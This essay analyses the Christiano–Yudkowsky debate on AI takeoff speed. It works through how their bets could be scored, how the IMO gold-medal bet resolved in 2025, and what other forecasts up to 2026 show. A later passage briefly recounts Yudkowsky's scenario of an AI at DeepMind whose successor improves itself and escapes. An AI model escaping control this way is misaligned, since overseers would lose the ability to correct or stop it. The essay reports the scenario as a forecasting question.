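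When Christiano pressed this point in September, Yudkowsky said he was trying to revise his claim. He now said that when *he* tried to use Christiano's style of thinking, it fit the past badly, and he could not see why it implied one thing and not another. This claim is much weaker, because the problem might be how he was using it.

Christiano softened his position in November. He wasn't sure that bets were a good use of time, and said that if he and Yudkowsky should just agree to disagree, it had been "particularly bad" of him to claim "the epistemic high ground". He said he had found Yudkowsky's commentary on his essay condescending and had wanted a nice way to show that Yudkowsky was more wrong than right.

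### How many trends it would take

In the comments, Christiano imagined Yudkowsky giving a 20% chance that something crazy would happen in some area, while Christiano gave 5%. They would collect five such questions, and Christiano would get a point if nothing crazy happened in any of them. We can use his figures to calculate how many questions such a test would need.

Assume that the trends are independent. Each break multiplies the odds by 20/5, or 4, in Yudkowsky's favour. Each trend that holds multiplies them by 95/80, or about 1.19, in Christiano's. If all five trends hold, the odds move towards Christiano by a factor of about 2.4, and if one breaks they move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. With twenty trends the results are more telling:

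| Breaks in 20 trends | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31:1 for Christiano |
| 1 | 6.5:1 for Christiano |
| 2 | 1.4:1 for Christiano |
| 3 | 3.4:1 for Yudkowsky |
| 4 | 16:1 for Yudkowsky |

Christiano's example of two surprises in twenty would have settled almost nothing, because that result is roughly as likely under his view as under Yudkowsky's. Suppose the judges declare Yudkowsky the winner whenever at least three of the twenty trends break. They will pick the wrong winner 8% of the time if Christiano's 5% is correct, and 21% of the time if Yudkowsky's 20% is. With forty trends and a threshold of five breaks, the error rates fall to about 5% and 8%. A few dozen trends would therefore be enough, as long as the views are this far apart. If the real disagreement is between 10% and 5%, equally strong evidence takes roughly six times as many.

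In practice the trends would be correlated. Yudkowsky expected occasional upward breaks when someone invented an important new algorithm, and one such invention could lift many benchmarks at once. If twenty benchmarks form four groups, and the benchmarks within each group rise and fall together, a few years without a break would favour Christiano by 2:1 instead of 31:1. A good basket would therefore need trends from many separate fields.

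The bettors would also have to define a break beforehand. Christiano passed on Karnofsky's suggestion to take ten quantities and count how many have a year with four times as much change as any earlier year.

The bigger obstacle was that Yudkowsky never adopted the 20%. He expected both of them to look up how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at similar figures. If they did, the basket could not favour either of them, but he would also have no grounds for saying that such breaks surprise gradualists more than they surprise him. He suggested that a fairer test of their worldviews would hide the graphs and give them only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011, so that they had to estimate the rest from their general picture of the world. However, both already knew a lot about the subjects they might choose.

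### Working back from the end

If two views give the same probability to everything we can observe before the end, no earlier test can distinguish them. Trust in the discontinuity view would then have to rest on its arguments about intelligence rather than on past successes, and Christiano could not count uneventful years as evidence for his view either.

Yudkowsky thought they could do better by starting from the different outcomes they expected and working backwards. He said that if spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, the world would begin to look a little more like the one Christiano expected. He guessed that at $10 trillion the evidence would favour Christiano by about 20:1. But Christiano had not said when spending would reach these levels, so the fact that it hadn't yet would never clearly count in Yudkowsky's favour.

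In return, he asked what signs would worry Christiano. Christiano named AI that could fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it was still small, and AI that could run a factory for building factories but had little economic effect. They also discussed an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before several years of rapid, AI-driven growth, and Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance that it would come before the end of the world. Even if we treat these as the same question, a proof would favour Yudkowsky by 2:1 at most.

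A reader who mostly shared Yudkowsky's outlook also proposed a test, offering to bet on a sudden jump in how long scientists can make mice live. He thought that the diseases of ageing have a common core, as intelligence may, and that fixing this core would fix them all at once.

The most promising disagreement, on 24 September, was about the size of single innovations. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea improved results more than quadrupling the computing power would. He accepted that the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, had exceeded that limit in 2017. By his reading of the original paper, it helped as much as using about 100 times the computing power for translating between English and German, and ten times for English and French. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size, and Christiano did not. They still had to decide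 which measurements were well enough established to count, and whether an idea that needed months of further engineering was still a single innovation. The only disagreement they turned into a bet was about the Mathematical Olympiad.

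## The Olympiad bet and the other forecasts, checked against events

The bet grew out of a comment Yudkowsky posted under the first log in November 2021. He wrote that theorem-proving programs had a lot of unused potential and might need one key trick, like the one behind AlphaGo, to realize it. He would "not be surprised at all" if a run of shocking headlines in 2023 were followed in 2024 by an AI meeting the IMO grand challenge, which is to win a gold medal at the Olympiad. Christiano replied that he put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, or even lower.

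### From 1% to 8%

A commenter mentioned that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%, because he had looked at the site's number, found it absurdly low and doubled it. He was predicting only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, not that anyone would satisfy the challenge's rule about publishing the AI's code before the contest.

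Christiano first raised his probability for 2024 to 2%, then gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. At Cotra's suggestion, he specified that he meant a gold medal, since a bronze would impress him much less. He had attended the 2008 Olympiad and was working from memory, so he went back to the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and asked how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. He thought gold was plausible in two of those years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points for it. He then raised his probability of gold to 8% and gave 4% to a harder event, an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

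His final number was therefore the same as that of Metaculus. Yudkowsky was betting against the crowd as much as against Christiano.

Yudkowsky also asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably say that something would not happen. In Yudkowsky's experience, people could do this about two years ahead, and sceptics who said "not for ten years" kept saying so until shortly before the event. Christiano said it depended on how long and robust a trend he had to work from. He had almost no trend for theorem-proving, because the field had received so little investment.

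### The terms and the stakes

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that could solve some olympiad problems. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn gold under the grand challenge's time limits. The "hardest problem" would normally be problem 6. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

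They staked credit, not money. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit (a doubling of the odds). If no AI did, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to 52% for Christiano without one. The updates are so uneven because both men expected the AIs to fail. Between seven and eight failures at these odds would cancel one success, much as in Christiano's imagined set of eight bets at 4% against 12%.

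One commenter thought even a doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano mostly agreed. He said the doubling is correct if the two are treated as bettors staking their credibility, but that the bet really compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano was uneasy about this too, and would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

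He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, these forecasts would rise by factors of 2 and 2.3. But he warned that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would provide little evidence about extrapolating trends or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem-proving had no real trend and was not crowded.

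### The 2024 and 2025 contests

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of 4.5 hours.

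The systems did solve problem 6, which only five contestants solved, the fewest for any problem that year. But Christiano's rule selected problem 3 as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra. The systems solved neither of that year's combinatorics problems.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his conditions for conceding on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The AI had to exist before 15 July and could submit only one proof per problem, in formal or ordinary language, with no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or choose the best of many full attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Shortly before the contest, traders gave a gold medal a 45% chance.

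Two companies then reported gold-medal scores. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described a Google DeepMind language model that solved five problems, working entirely in ordinary language. It had general hints on olympiad problems in its instructions and access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that had used no tools or internet.

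| Condition | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and gold threshold | 28, needed 29 | 35, needed 35 | 35, needed 35 |
| Contest time limit | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Graders | Two prominent mathematicians | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists |
| "Hardest problem" under the rule | Problem 3, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved |

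Google DeepMind's result is enough to settle the bet in Yudkowsky's favor, even for someone who doubts OpenAI's grading. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, thought the result was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. Christiano was right about that, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the outcome doesn't show that Christiano forecast better than he did. The same is true of a side forecast from 2021, when Christiano gave an AI that won gold only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say 50%, but Yudkowsky did not give a number.

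### What the medal was worth

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano looked back at his forecast on Manifold and said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. His early, more extreme numbers were a different kind of mistake, since he had corrected them within a week without any new AI results. He attributed them to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field and to Yudkowsky's choice of the item they disagreed about most.

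A gold medal also depends on which problems come up, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 set was lucky for the models. On a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, five of the six problems rated between 5 and 25, and the other rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Earlier models had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI's analyst thought the real advance was in reliability, because the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. Christiano had already worried about an easy year when he set his 8%, so the lucky set does not cancel his loss, though it does make the medal a noisy measure of AI progress.

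One bit is also little evidence because Yudkowsky did not expect the result either. He gave it 16%, so by his own estimate he would lose the bet five times out of six. One commenter under the 2022 post had said 30%, and the result favors that commenter over Yudkowsky almost as much as it favors Yudkowsky over Christiano. A reader who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky would still trust him twice as much after updating on the medal.

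Christiano had mainly feared that a more traditional theorem prover would narrowly win gold in an easy year. Instead, the winners were language models, and Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing time per problem. In 2022 Christiano had planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff if an AI won, because a win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of machine learning. That reason is weaker than he expected, since the medals came from mainstream language-model development, which was crowded and well funded by 2025. But such fast improvement in a crowded field is somewhat hard for a gradualist to explain.

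### The other forecasts

Both men also gave probabilities for an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof, found with AI, came in November 2026, before any period of rapid AI-driven growth. If we ignore that they answered slightly different questions, their figures give a likelihood ratio of between 1.2 and just under 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is at most about one more bit of evidence. The two results are not independent, so multiplying this ratio by the one from the Olympiad, which gives up to 4:1, would overstate the evidence for Yudkowsky. Both results may have happened because AI turned out to be better at mathematics than Christiano expected.

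His forecast about Nvidia was badly wrong. The company was worth a little over $500 billion in September 2021, and in October 2025 it became the first to reach $5 trillion. Microsoft and Alphabet, also heavily exposed to AI, roughly doubled in value over the same period. To match their growth, Nvidia would have had to lose about four-fifths of its value relative to theirs. Yudkowsky gets no credit for the miss, because he had not forecast the opposite and because a person can misjudge one company's share price and still be right about takeoff.

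Christiano predicted the direction of coding assistants better than the speed of their growth. In his example, Codex would earn $10 million in 2022 and double its income every year, which would have brought it to $80 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion a year about six months after its public release. The comparison is loose because Christiano was talking about one OpenAI product, but the market clearly grew much faster than his example. Yudkowsky would have won the bet they discussed, but he would also have won it if there had been a flop, so this tells us little about his view.

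Christiano also expected AI to speed up AI research noticeably before takeoff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. This resembles the first step of the feedback loop that Christiano described in 2021, although he was talking about the whole field and METR studied one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

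Yudkowsky had not ruled this out. In his comments on Christiano's essay, recorded in their discussion log, he sketched a scenario in which an AI inside DeepMind was "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs" before its successor improved itself and escaped. The two views differ in how long that stage lasts and how much it changes the world. Christiano expected a long series of visible accelerations, so a measured doubling without a takeoff fits his view somewhat better. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, because Yudkowsky never said how probable such a stage was.

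Yudkowsky's remark about a $50 billion project is unusual because he said in advance that the event would favour his opponent. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI's third quarter. Added to revenue of about $10 billion, this implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, or over $80 billion a year. That passes Yudkowsky's threshold if all of OpenAI counts as a single AI project, in which case Christiano earns a little credit. The figures include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show whether spending on training any one model has passed the threshold. Christiano also assumed, in a comment on the bet, that he gave $1 billion training runs a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did, but Yudkowsky again gave no number.

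The time AI takes to cross the human range has been short in mathematics, as Yudkowsky predicted. The OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted about 15 months from a model that scored 12% on the AIME, a US qualifying exam, to gold at the Olympiad. Measured from the program OpenAI announced in early 2022, the crossing took about three and a half years. Both periods are much shorter than the decades of gradual progress in Go. But two skills chosen after the results were known do not establish a trend, and Christiano never said the crossing times would stay constant. Yudkowsky also expected Christiano to accept the trend, so it cannot be evidence for one of them over the other.

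Their forecasts about economic growth remain unresolved. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world suddenly ended. Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Ordinary growth up to 2026 is consistent with both forecasts. Under the same post, Yudkowsky stressed that he had first named several events he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy, average programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until after the main danger from AI had passed.

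### Who was right about "biological anchors"

The largest recent argument over credit concerns Cotra's 2020 report, whose central estimate for transformative AI was around 2050. Yudkowsky attacked its method in a December 2021 essay. He later called that critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said that Open Philanthropy's use of the forecast reflected badly on the organisation, which had sponsored the report. He added that he had expected his essay to have no effect on Open Philanthropy.

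Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, compared what each of them had said beforehand. Cotra was largely correct that AI would improve mainly through more computing power and better algorithms, both growing at measurable rates. She also came close on how much companies would be willing to spend. Her big mistake was to estimate algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. As a result, she expected the effective computing power for training to grow 3.6-fold each year, and it grew 10.7-fold. She had written in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

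Yudkowsky had argued that some new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far. He thinks the nearest thing, the jump around 2024 when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, was too small to count. But Yudkowsky had also said that powerful AI would come sooner than Cotra's date, because people would look for better methods if the existing ones were too slow. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky was right about the timing, although the existing methods turned out to be fast enough.

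This credit is still provisional. Cotra's date looks too late because current forecasts are earlier, but those could also be wrong. The new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted could still arrive before AI transforms the world. Only the path up to 2026 can be scored now, and Cotra described it in much more detail than Yudkowsky did.

Alexander also reports that the forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. This is a retrodiction, and agreement with today's opinion is a weak test of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, makes a stronger claim for the model. He recalls that he changed its parameters at the time and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the parameters. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.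 If his memory is right, he deserves credit for choosing better parameters in advance, but the result is less of a success for the model, because Cotra used it and got a date twenty years after his.
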